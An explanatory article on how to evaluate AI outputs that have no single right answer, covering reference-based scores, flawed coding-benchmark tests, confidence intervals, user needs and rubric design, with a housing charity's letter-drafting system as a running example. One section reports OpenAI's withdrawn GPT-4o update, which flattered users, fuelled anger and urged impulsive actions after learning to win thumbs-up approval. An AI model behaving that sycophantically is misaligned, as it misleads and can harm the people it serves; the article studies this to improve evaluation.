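# How to judge AI outputs that have no single right answer

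## What changes when there is no answer key

To evaluate an AI system, someone runs it on a set of inputs and judges the outputs. For a long time, this mostly meant writing down the correct answers in advance and having a program count the matches. People now use language models, AI systems that produce text, for many tasks that have no answer key, such as writing letters, planning, summarizing and giving advice. Two good letters about the same matter may hardly share a sentence. These tasks are open-ended, meaning that several substantively different outputs are acceptable, so the evaluator has to decide what makes an output acceptable before counting the acceptable ones.

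### Three kinds of task in one letter

Some tasks have one correct answer. A spam filter, for example, gives each message one of two labels. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, points out that two evaluators who accept the same reference labels will calculate the same accuracy from the same predictions. A few of those labels may be wrong or doubtful, but scoring predictions against them is mechanical.

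Other tasks have many solutions but still allow firm checks. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of 77 everyday jobs for AI agents, systems that can search the web and use other tools by themselves. One job is to recommend one to three studio flats to rent. There is no list of right flats, and any such list would go out of date as flats were let. Instead, the benchmark sets conditions that an acceptable output must meet. The monthly cost must match a program's recalculation and stay under the tenant's cap, and the property's own listing page must support the rent and the availability date. Quite different sets of flats can meet these conditions. Huang and colleagues describe the principle as fixing the standard of completion and leaving the solution free.

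Some qualities can't be looked up or recalculated by a program. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* gives the example of a web tool that takes a company's description and returns a colour palette and a motto in a small structured file. Software can confirm that the file has the right structure and that the colours contrast enough for people with poor sight, but deciding whether the motto is punchy requires judgement.

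A single output often has some parts with one right answer, some that many answers could satisfy, and some that call for judgment. Suppose a housing charity uses an AI system to draft replies to tenants' questions, and a caseworker reads each draft before sending it. One tenant writes that her landlord wants to raise the rent from £800 to £860 a month, and asks how much more she would pay over a year and what she can do about it. The draft must say £720. It must also point her to a page of the charity's current guidance that covers rent increases, offer an appointment that is free, and fit on one side of paper, which dozens of different letters could do. And it should be clear to someone who is worried, put the urgent step first, and neither frighten her nor promise too much. Two experienced caseworkers would write that part differently, and each might be happy to send the other's version.

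Parts of a letter can still be right or wrong even when there is no single right way to write it. Raschka advises directly testing whatever you can parse, run or look up, and saving slower judgement for the rest.

### Scoring a text against a reference

Machine translation researchers had to score outputs with several good answers long before people asked language models to write letters. Papineni (2002) wrote that there is "no single gold standard" to compare a translation with. The score he described, BLEU, therefore compares the machine's text with translations by professionals, preferably several. For runs of one, two, three and four words, a program calculates the share of the machine's runs that also occur in the references. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, lowered if the machine's text is too short. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*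 (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn) works through a sentence about a man boarding a plane to Miami. If punctuation marks count as words, 15 of its 18 single words match, as do 10 of 17 pairs, 5 of 16 triples and 3 of 15 runs of four. The shares are 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20, and their geometric mean is about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of similar measures for summaries, which count the words and word sequences that a summary shares with summaries written by people.

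BLEU's weakness is that it matches words rather than meaning. In a 2005 evaluation by the US standards body NIST, one reference translation reported that an Iranian minister "would boycott" a conference. A machine-aided translation said "will not attend", and BLEU gave no credit for those words, or for "interfering" in place of "meddling". Human judges ranked the entry containing that sentence first of seven, while BLEU ranked it sixth. The comparison was slightly unfair, because English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine-made phrases and editing the result. BLEU agreed much more closely with the judges on the other six entries, which were fully automatic and similar in design. Among those six, it accounted for 87% of the variation in the judges' scores for meaning, but the figure fell to 14% when the human-assisted entry was included.

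It also failed to penalize nonsense. Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated that one could shuffle the Miami sentence in at least 40,320 ways without lowering its score.

Comparing outputs with reference answers is even less reliable for short, open-ended exchanges. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) reports on a system that had to ask somebody about cooking fish. It produced "Do you like to cook fish?" and scored 0.07 against the only reference, "What's your favourite fish to cook?" The reference invites a story and the system's question invites a yes or no, which could justify a lower score. But "Hello!" scored only 0.05 against 25 reference greetings that included "Hello." The study averaged over references, and in the two collections where the references differed most from one another, scores fell as the number of references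 rose. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), an earlier survey, found that comparison with references generally becomes less reliable as tasks become more open-ended.

*What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that the older scores BLEU and ROUGE were still used as primary indicators, usually alongside newer measures. The share of papers using a judge model, an AI model that grades the outputs, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, when it was slightly higher than the share using human graders.

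### Tests that reject working code

Computer code looks like a way out. A test runs the program and checks what it does, so the wording ought not to matter.

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the best-known benchmark of this kind. It has 500 problems from real open-source Python projects. The AI system reads a bug report and changes the code, and the fix counts if it passes tests the system has never seen. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers vetted the problems, and each problem was reviewed by three of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark, still estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty.

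The true share seems to be higher. OpenAI, which assembled the set in 2024, later reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that the description did not specify, so many working fixes failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned.

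In one task, an AI system has to fix a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs but ignores a certain kind of annotation in the code. The programmer who originally fixed it happened to name a new function `get_annotation`, and the tests import a function by that name, which the task description doesn't mention. An AI system can fix the tool correctly but give its function a different name, and it will then fail because the import breaks before any test checks a diagram.

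OpenAI chose those 138 problems because a model kept failing them, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500 even if every problem outside the audit is sound.

The cause is much the same as with BLEU. People wrote the tests to check one particular change, so the tests partly reflect the details of that change. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on experience with the coding benchmark Terminal Bench and calls such a checker "built backwards from one answer". He recommends the laborious process of repeatedly running agents on the task, looking at the approaches they try, and making the checker accept every valid one, including those its author had not thought of.

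Tests can also err in the other direction. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. (METR, an independent evaluator, adds that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after criticism.) OpenAI found both faults when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it had recommended. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and some because they accept incomplete repairs, and withdraws the recommendation. A set of tests is an answer key only for the properties it covers, so somebody still has to judge whether those are the properties that matter.

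### From "is it correct?" to "how many are good enough?"

The charity needs to ask what share of the drafts is good enough for the people who use them, and how well the evidence supports that figure. It cannot settle whether its system is any good by comparing drafts with a model letter, and tests will cover only part of each draft.

An ordinary exam also produces a share of answers marked as good, but its individual marks need no defense because they come from a key. Without a key, each mark is a claim that a draft was good enough, and an outsider may reasonably ask what supports it. The share matters because the system may draft a different letter each time it gets the same question, so one good draft proves little, and because nobody can read in advance every draft it will ever write.

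"Good enough for the people who use them" means meeting specific needs. The tenant needs a letter that she can understand and act on. The caseworker needs a draft that takes less time to check than to write. A plain letter can meet both needs even when a more elegant one does not. The evaluator doesn't have to find the best letter. Comparing two drafts is often easier than grading either alone, but Raschka notes that winning such a comparison does not show that a draft is fit for use, since both may be bad.

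The full requirement is the bar: what counts as a good enough output, what share of outputs must be so, and with what confidence.

### Three things called confidence

The word "confidence" causes trouble because people who report evaluations use it for three different quantities. In *Evals*, a page of the Open Practice Library, which collects working methods for software teams, Gerlach (2026) suggests telling the people in charge "92% confidence across 200 test cases, up from 78% last month". Gerlach also gives the example of a team saying it is "85% confident" that its system gives helpful and accurate responses.

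The 92% in the first phrase is a pass rate (184 of 200 outputs passed), although read literally the phrase sounds like a 92% chance that something is true. The pass rate is useful, but it describes only this sample, and a different 200 cases would have given a somewhat different number. The charity wants to know about the drafts its system will write next month.

Statistics deals with that gap, using "confidence" in a technical sense. If a system passes 184 of 200 cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is about 87% to 95%. The 95% confidence level describes the method. If a team repeatedly drew 200 new cases and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true pass rate. A high pass rate can still be a less precise estimate than a mediocre one. At the same 95% confidence level, a system that passes 12,000 of 20,000 cases has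 a pass rate of 60%, with an interval that extends less than one percentage point either side, so the team can be nearly certain that the system is mediocre. A system that passes all 20 of 20 cases has an interval that extends down to about 83%.

The third sense is the strength of the whole argument, which no formula can calculate. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn. Suppose the charity's staff had made up the 200 questions themselves, in tidy sentences, about the problems they know best. The calculation would still give 87% to 95%, but that would be weak evidence of how the system handles a message typed on a phone by a tenant who has just found the locks changed. Gerlach advises teams to mix common situations with edge cases, hostile inputs and past failures, and accepts synthetic data as a starting point. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the pass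 rate on such a mixture is a good estimate of everyday performance only to the extent that the mixture resembles everyday use. The grading matters just as much, because a grader who passes every polite letter will give high marks to any system that writes politely.

Gerlach could have written more carefully that 184 of the 200 sampled outputs passed and that, with 95% confidence, the true pass rate is between about 87% and 95%, provided that the cases resemble those users bring and the graders applied sound criteria. Evaluators spend most of their effort justifying those two assumptions, and sometimes present their support as a structured argument.

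### Is it only taste?

A sceptic may object that this precision is meaningless because, if no answer is right, a pass is just somebody's preference, and 184 preferences are no better than one. Benchmark designers take a version of this worry seriously, and Bercovich tells them to reject any task with subjective grading, such as "make this game more fun". That is good advice for a benchmark, since its designers can choose other tasks, but the charity cannot limit the questions it receives to those with one right reply.

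Caseworkers who would never agree on the best reply can still agree that some drafts are unacceptable, so the sceptic is also wrong about the lower end of the scale. They can reject a draft without discussion if it tells the tenant she would pay £600 more a year, invents a telephone number or answers a question about repairs. The NIST translations give a small real example. Two judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5. The sentence about the boycott got a 5 and a 4 for meaning, and a rival translation of the same passage got a 3 and a 2. The judges gave different scores to both sentences, but if an acceptable translation is one that scores 4 or above, they agree that the first is acceptable and the second is not.

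That example is one pair of sentences, chosen to make a point. In a more systematic test by Huang and colleagues, two people independently scored 72 parts of the outputs from 16 tasks on a five-point scale, with written descriptions of what a 1, a 3 and a 5 look like. Their agreement was 0.64 on kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Taste alone would not produce that much agreement. But 0.64 is well short of 1, and some drafts will be borderline enough that reasonable graders differ about them. Graders can also agree on the wrong standard, for instance by rewarding drafts so thorough that tenants find them impossible to read.

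Without an answer key, evaluation starts with what users need from the output. The evaluator writes criteria based on those needs, decides which combination of results lets an output pass, and looks at how well competent people do the same job. The evaluator then chooses test cases and graders, decides how to handle disagreements between graders, and works out how many outputs someone has to check. An AI model can take over some of the grading once people have measured its errors. The last step is deciding whether to use the system, and that decision needs to be reviewed whenever the system or its users change.

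## Finding out what users need from the output

To decide how good an output must be, an evaluator has to know how it will be used. A meeting summary may simply remind someone who attended of what people agreed. A colleague who missed the meeting and will move a launch date because of the summary needs far more from it. Microsoft's guidance for designers, *Define good output quality*, advises judging an output by what the user has to do with it. It warns that a team that applies the same criteria to a summary and a recommendation can miss real faults and mark down useful work.

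### From use to requirement

Designers of machines and software faced this problem long before language models. The international standard *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO 9241-11, 2018) defines usability as the extent to which "specified users" can achieve "specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction" in a specified context. Effectiveness is about how accurate and complete the results are. Efficiency is about the time, effort, money and materials they take, and satisfaction about how the user responds.

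Under this definition, usability is an outcome of use, not a property of the product alone. So nobody can judge the housing charity's drafts until someone has named who will use them and for what work. ISO counts as users both the people who operate a system and those who use its output, so the tenant is a user even though she never touches the charity's AI system.

The standard doesn't describe how to get from there to a requirement. A later technical report from ISO (2023) lists documents a team can write, including a description of the context of use, a report on user needs and a specification of user requirements. Written in that order, they take the team from what people do to something an evaluator can test.

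Finding out what users need from an AI output mostly means answering five questions. Who uses it? What do they do with it next? What harm does a bad output do, and to whom? How easily can the user spot the fault? What would the user have without the system?

The charity's caseworker uses the draft as the start of a reply, and the tenant uses the reply to decide what to do about her landlord. The caseworker can fix a clumsy draft in a few minutes, but if a wrong legal deadline gets through, the tenant, who is the person least able to notice the error, may lose her chance to challenge an eviction.

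Some faults are obvious at a glance, such as a reply about repairs to a question about rent, but a wrong date looks like a right one. In a similar example from Microsoft, meeting notes record that a team discussed delaying a launch and decided nothing. A bad AI summary lists the delay as a decision and adds that Alex will update the roadmap. Anyone who was at the meeting would object, but a colleague who missed it would have no reason to, because the bad summary is crisper than the accurate one.

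Gerlach recommends setting the target by what the use requires and what existed before the system. A modest pass rate may be a large improvement if nobody could do the task before, or only at great expense, but the target is much higher if people already do it well. The charity's caseworkers already write sound replies, so its target will be high. A lower pass rate might be acceptable for a service that answers tenants who write at midnight and now hear nothing until morning, but only if its bad answers do less harm than the wait.

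Evaluators need to work with users to answer these questions. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough attempt to do this in China. The team began with 20 patients and caregivers and 16 community health workers, who told stories about using health chatbots, joined focus groups and watched demonstrations. The difficulties they raised were mostly about managing the conversation rather than medical accuracy. People didn't know how to start it, how to correct the chatbot when it misunderstood them, or how to steer it. Residents and researchers also swapped roles, with residents helping to define success and researchers trying existing chatbots as if they were patients. Pilots then revealed problems that even a doctor carefully grading the chatbot's answers would have missed. In Beijing, 12 of 20 patients preferred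 to speak rather than type, and in another pilot, only 4 of 10 people in mountainous areas completed a consultation, because of poor connections.

On a smaller scale, the charity can time caseworkers as they write replies, sit beside them while they correct drafts, and ask a few tenants to read a letter and say in their own words what they are supposed to do.

Translators and their clients have learned to agree on what users need before anyone measures quality. The Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) framework, which grew out of a European research project in the early 2010s, makes this a formal step. The parties first specify the translation's readers, purpose, style and technical terms. The evaluator then picks the error types that matter under those specifications from a long catalogue and looks for them. A stiff, literal translation may be all an engineer needs to find out what a foreign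 patent covers, but the same stiffness would ruin an advertisement. Agreeing in advance also stops either side from changing the standard after seeing the results.

### The charity's bar

Suppose the charity has done its timing. A caseworker takes 12 minutes to write a reply, and 3 minutes to check and lightly edit a usable draft. If the draft is unusable, the caseworker loses those 3 minutes and then writes the reply anyway, which makes 15. When a share *p* of the drafts is usable, the average time per reply in minutes is

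3*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 − 12*p*

| Share of drafts usable | Average minutes per reply |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15 |
| 25% | 12 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 75% | 6 |
| 83.3% | 5 |
| 85% | 4.8 |
| 100% | 3 |

The system breaks even at 25% and saves time above that. The charity wants to do more than break even because it has a backlog. It aims to bring the average down to 5 minutes, so that a caseworker can answer 12 tenants an hour instead of 5. Setting 15 − 12*p* equal to 5 gives 83.3%, which the charity rounds up to 85%.

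The result depends on accurate timings. If caseworkers typically spent 8 minutes trying to fix a bad draft before giving up on it, an unusable draft would take up 20 minutes. The break-even point would rise to 47%, and meeting the 5-minute target would require 88% of drafts to be usable. If checking a usable draft took 5 minutes, the system could meet the target only if every draft were usable.

A reliability of 99% would be better, but reaching it takes more work. Gerlach cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that each further nine of reliability (from 90% to 99% to 99.9%) takes about as much effort as all the earlier ones together. The charity can use its calculation to decide when to stop improving reliability.

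The calculation also has a serious gap, because it treats all unusable drafts alike. A system could put a wrong legal deadline in 15% of its drafts and still meet the 85%, as long as the caseworkers caught every one. The charity therefore sets a separate limit: serious errors, meaning those that could cost a tenant money or a home, may occur in at most 1% of drafts. It takes this figure from its caseworkers, whose own replies contain a serious error about once in a hundred before anybody checks them. (Measuring how well people do a job takes some care, and has a section of its own.)

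This fairly compares unchecked drafts with unchecked replies, but it assumes that caseworkers catch as many errors in the machine's drafts as they and their colleagues catch in one another's work. They may catch fewer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects in a preregistered study of physicians, and a busy caseworker reading a fluent letter is in much the same position. So the 3 minutes have to include looking up any deadline in the draft. Otherwise the charity meets its target by skipping the check that makes the system safe to use.

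The full bar is now that at least 85% of drafts are usable and at most 1% contain a serious error, each with 95% confidence. This means that the lower bound, the lowest true pass rate compatible with the test sample at that confidence level, must be at least 85%, and the highest compatible rate of serious errors must be at most 1%. A sample in which exactly 85% of drafts pass does not meet the bar, because the true pass rate could easily be lower. The 95% figure is a convention and does not come from the charity's work. Someone thinking mainly of the tenants might well want more certainty about the serious errors than about the minutes.

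All of this depends on what counts as a "usable" draft. The minutes measure only the caseworker's time, and a hurried caseworker could approve a letter that no tenant would understand. The criteria for a usable draft therefore have to include the tenant's needs, which are harder to find out than how long a caseworker takes.

### What users like

OpenAI's experience in April 2025 is a warning against relying on counts of how many outputs people like. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI could see the problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the previous version,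 which took about a day.

The update had generally done well in OpenAI's offline evaluations (tests on fixed sets of inputs), including those that tested its behaviour. It had also done well in the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and how much they used it.

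OpenAI has expert testers talk to each new model before launch. Some of them warned that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more worried about changes in tone and style, and the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, though OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. The company's pre-release checks did not include a test for it either. OpenAI chose to rely on its good numbers over the testers' vague unease.

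OpenAI's early explanation of the fault helps show why the A/B test missed it. Among other changes, the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals in training. It believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also counted thumbs ratings, and a model that has learned to win approval will do well on that measure. The test was therefore unlikely to reveal this fault.

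Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence of them is indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models earlier, and publish known limitations with each update. This account is OpenAI's own and gives no figures for any of the tests, so outsiders can't tell how much users preferred the update or how many testers had doubts.

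A tenant might be delighted by a letter saying that her landlord cannot raise the rent, but if he can, she needs to know that and what she can still do. Her opinion of the letter still matters, because ISO's definition of usability includes satisfaction and she may not read a letter that annoys her. Complaints are probably more useful than compliments. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, while a thumbs-up may mean only that the user found the answer agreeable.

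More systematic evidence comes from health care. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, randomly assigned people with an upcoming doctor's appointment to either a chatbot that guided them through preparing for it or a plain chatbot built on the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their analysis covers 802 American adults. Both patients and clinicians preferred the guided chatbot. Of the patients who answered a survey, 74% felt prepared after using it, compared with 57% for the plain one. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design judged 67% of the guided sessions comprehensive, compared with 51% of the plain ones.

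Yet when Tan and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings conversation by conversation, they found no significant correlation between any survey answer and any clinical rating. Their conclusion that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality is somewhat stronger than the data allow, because they tested for at least a moderate correlation and could have missed a weak one. Most of the clinicians' ratings were also high, and this lack of variation makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, a team with only the patients' ratings would have had little idea which conversations a doctor would have faulted.

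The preparation was meant for the appointment, but neither measure covers what happened there. Tan and colleagues asked patients about their appointments two weeks later, and only 59 of those who replied had seen a clinician. About 72% of the patients who had used the structured chatbot raised the topics they had prepared, compared with 69% of the others. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance.

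### When a good answer doesn't help

Experts may approve of an output that still leaves its user no better off. A randomised trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, shows how large this gap can be. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one in which a young man develops a severe headache after a night out. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to say what the condition in a scenario might be and what they would do about it, such as see a GP or go to hospital. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which for most was a search engine.

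Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) reports that models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and picked a suitable next step 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and picked a suitable next step less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people using search engines did better at identifying the condition, getting it right more than 40% of the time.

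A patient at home mostly needs to know what to do next. On that measure, the score fell by only 12 percentage points, which is less striking than the fall from 95% to 35%, but it started at just 56%. An evaluator who began with the patient's need would have worried about that 56% before any member of the public used the models.

Some of the loss occurred before the models answered. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that participants often didn't know what information a model needed, and that small differences in wording produced very different answers. Science News describes two people who consulted GPT-4o about the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" got advice to seek help immediately.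 The other, who described a "terrible headache", got a suggestion that it was a migraine and advice to rest in a dark room, which could have been fatal.

The rest of the loss occurred after the models had answered. They often mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants struggled to tell which were which. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. These explanations are less certain than the main figures because the researchers inspected only 30 of the conversations by hand.

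The participants were also acting out somebody else's symptoms, and people who are really ill might describe their own better or worse. The researchers ran the trial in late 2024, with some of the best models available then. Current models are far more capable and may be better at asking for what a user has left out, so 34.5% is not a reliable estimate for today's chatbots.

Newer trials don't settle whether the gap has closed. Tan and colleagues used a later model but compared one chatbot with another, and measured preparation for a visit rather than a decision about what to do. Li and colleagues tested their chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o mini, with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. Half of them also had short video lessons on how to use it, and they showed more awareness of their own health needs in the conversations, with an average score of 2.95 against 2.34 for the rest. That supports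 the Oxford view that the exchange between person and model is a weak point, and suggests that it is partly fixable. The trial had no ordinary-care group, so it can't show that people were better off with the chatbot than without it.

The Oxford results suggest that the charity's tenants will leave out facts that matter. A tenant who asks how long she has to respond to a notice may not mention its date, and a draft that assumes one could be correct for some other tenant but wrong for her. The charity therefore needs drafts that ask for a missing fact or flag it to the caseworker, and it needs to test on messages as tenants write them. The urgent step also needs to stand out from the rest of the letter, because correct advice in the fifth paragraph may help as little as the diagnoses that participants ignored.

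### Users with different needs

The caseworker wants a short draft with its sources marked so that she can check it quickly. A frightened tenant may want more explanation and no clutter. Sometimes the system can produce two outputs, in this case a plain letter and a note that gives the caseworker the source of each date. When everyone has to share one output, somebody has to decide whose need comes first. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawn update, acknowledges that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

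A system may also serve some people better than others, which an overall average can hide. The lessons in Li and colleagues' trial raised health awareness by about 0.6 points overall, but by 0.76 among people aged 40 and over and 0.38 among younger people. Urban participants gained 0.73 points and rural participants 0.53, although the team had set out to help places with few resources.

The charity could have the same problem. Suppose four in five of its questions come from tenants who write fluent English, and 90% of the drafts for them are usable, compared with 65% for the other tenants. The average is exactly 85%, even though more than a third of the drafts for the other tenants are unusable.

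An average is still the right measure for some purposes. The charity derived its 85% from caseworkers' time, and minutes saved on one reply can make up for minutes lost on another. Even when only 65% of drafts are usable, a reply takes 7.2 minutes on average instead of 12. The less fluent tenants therefore also get their answers sooner than they would without the system, provided the caseworkers catch the bad drafts.

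Harm doesn't average out in this way. A tenant who misses a deadline gains nothing from the accuracy of other people's letters. If one group asked a twentieth of the questions, a system could make serious errors in a fifth of that group's drafts and in nobody else's, and its overall rate would still be 1%. This is the best argument for a minimum standard that the system has to meet even for the group it serves worst. Such a standard also gives developers a reason to work on cases they would otherwise neglect. But it can keep a useful system from everybody because of a group it serves only moderately well. A system can also fail the standard by chance, because among a dozen small groups, one will probably look bad in any given sample even if the system treats them all alike.

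Separate standards for each group of users make most sense when the groups' needs differ. A tenant who has been locked out needs a phone number in the first line, unlike someone planning to move next spring. But somebody has to define the groups and justify giving one a lower standard than another. Separate standards also require more checking, because each group needs a sample large enough to support its own figure.

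The charity keeps its 85% figure as an average because it concerns caseworkers' time. It would like to hold every group of tenants to the 1% limit, but it can't check enough drafts for the small groups to show that they meet it. So it applies the limit to all drafts together, lists the results by group, and has a caseworker look into each serious error to see whether the same kind of tenant keeps being affected.

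## Writing criteria that allow many good answers

The charity requires at least 85% of drafts to be usable, but two caseworkers could interpret "usable" differently. One might accept any letter she can fix in a few minutes, while another might reject any letter he would not have written himself. The charity therefore writes criteria to define the word. Each criterion is one condition that an output meets, fails, or meets to a stated degree, and the set of criteria for a task is its rubric.

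A good rubric strictly requires what users need and leaves everything else open. As with SWE-bench's tests, the risk is that accidental features of one good answer become requirements.

### Requirements without a model answer

For each task in EverydayBench, the benchmark that includes the search for a studio flat, Huang and colleagues had at least three people write the criteria and agree at every step. These writers began with what the request says, which for the flat includes a cap on the monthly cost and another on the cash needed to move in. Then they added what the user would reasonably expect without saying so, such as advice on preparing for the cold for someone moving from Florida to Minnesota. The average task has 7.6 criteria.

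Failures to meet unstated requirements account for more than a quarter of the places where four high-scoring systems lost points. In one task, a user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, for short-term letting, and asks for a quick check of the market. If local rules forbid letting a whole home for short stays, the plan fails however good the market is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote only that the property must be legally eligible, and didn't check the rules. But rubric writers can most easily let in their own taste when they add unstated requirements, and even if three people agree on a requirement, they may simply share a habit.

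The writers next decided how to check each criterion. A program tests anything it can settle from the submission alone, such as whether the monthly cost adds up. For claims about the outside world, an AI model compares what the agent wrote with the web page it cited. If the page won't open, the claim counts as unverified rather than false. The remaining criteria are matters of judgement, such as whether a recommendation weighs the tenant's trade-offs.

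For these, the writers divided each task into components and described what earns a score of 1, 3 or 5 on each. A 5 means the component is fully and satisfactorily fulfilled, a 3 that it is partly fulfilled, and a 1 that it is missing or largely unsatisfied. For the flats, an answer might score 5 for an explanation that lets the tenant choose between them, 3 for a ranking without reasons, and 1 for a bare list of links. A judge model sees the results of the other checks and scores every component, and the total is a weighted average of those scores.

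One agent might recommend one cheap flat an hour from the centre, while another recommends three more expensive ones near a station. Both can score well if they meet the conditions on cost and evidence and show the tenant what she would give up. Before using the criteria, the writers tested them on good and bad pilot outputs and revised them until valid alternatives passed and outputs with known faults lost points.

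As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, this standard covers only the visible properties of the work, not whether the user was pleased with it. It also needs three people to work on every task, which the charity cannot manage when new questions arrive every day. The charity's criteria have to fit any question a tenant might ask.

The charity can still adopt the practice of checking answers against a source. The criterion "agrees with our current guidance" stays right when the law changes, unlike "says two months". When Huang and colleagues rescored the same outputs after 30 days, the average score had fallen from 69% to 61%, because web pages had changed and no longer supported some claims.

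### Points for and against

HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) uses expert criteria on a much larger scale. It consists mostly of conversations with patients, as Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) note in *Medmarks*. Physicians wrote its yes-or-no criteria, which number 48,562 according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Each criterion carries points based on its importance, and some carry negative points because they describe things a reply should not do.

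Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give the usual formula for such a rubric:

score = points for all the criteria met ÷ all the positive points available

Suppose the charity gave 5 points for including the urgent step, 3 for offering an appointment and 2 for plain language, and subtracted 6 for an invented deadline. A letter that did everything well would score 10 out of 10, but the same letter with an invented deadline would score 4. A vague letter that offered an appointment in plain language but left out the urgent step would score higher, at 5. Without the negative criterion, the letter with the dangerous invented deadline would still score 10.

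Some evidence suggests that negative criteria are worth having. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested a rubric for web search on 2,000 pairs of result sets. A model's choice of the better set matched people's choice 79.3% of the time with the full rubric and 72.8% without the negative criteria. Weighting all the criteria equally barely changed the match rate (79.0%), so at least in that setting, the choice of criteria mattered far more than their weights.

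But points let strengths make up for a fault. If the charity had taken away only 3 points for the invented deadline, the dangerous letter would have scored 7 and ranked above the vague one.

A high score on a physician's rubric is not quite the same as a good answer. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the example answers people wrote for HealthBench did not score highly on its own criteria. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), physicians' answers scored higher than a set of "bad" ones on expert rubrics only about 60% of the time. The physicians may have written hasty answers, or the criteria together may require more than any sensible doctor would say at once.

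### Sets of acceptable contents

If someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, two answers can name entirely different dishes and be equally good. A list of required facts can't express this. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem in GAMUT, a benchmark of 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses.

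The rubric's author first describes how the contents of a good answer fit together. An item can be a single fact, a list in which everything is required, a list from which some items are enough, a process whose order matters, or a relationship between things. The author also marks each item as critical, valuable or context. Fixed rules then turn this description into yes-or-no checks. For example, a critical list of seven possible dishes becomes one critical check that the answer names at least two, plus a less important check for each dish. Any two dishes satisfy the critical check, and further dishes earn a little extra.

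A judge model decides whether an answer meets each check, partly meets it, doesn't address it or contradicts it. These verdicts score 1, 0.5, 0 and −2, and a contradiction counts as two checks in the average. If an answer meets three of four critical checks and doesn't address the fourth, its score for critical content is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. If it contradicts the fourth, the score is (3 − 2) ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.2. Critical content makes up 60% of the final score, valuable content 30% and context 10%.

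GAMUT measures whether an answer contains enough of the right facts. A dish outside the list of seven doesn't change the score, so a valid dish that the author overlooked earns no points, and an invented one may go unpenalized. Extra coverage earns points, which suits someone curious about food better than a worried tenant who needs one page.

### Criteria that shut out good answers

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), a catalogue of faults in rubrics, includes criteria that require one tool, method or structure when several would work. If the task is to write Python code that reads a table from a file, the rubric should give points for reading the table correctly with any software library, unless the user asked for a particular one.

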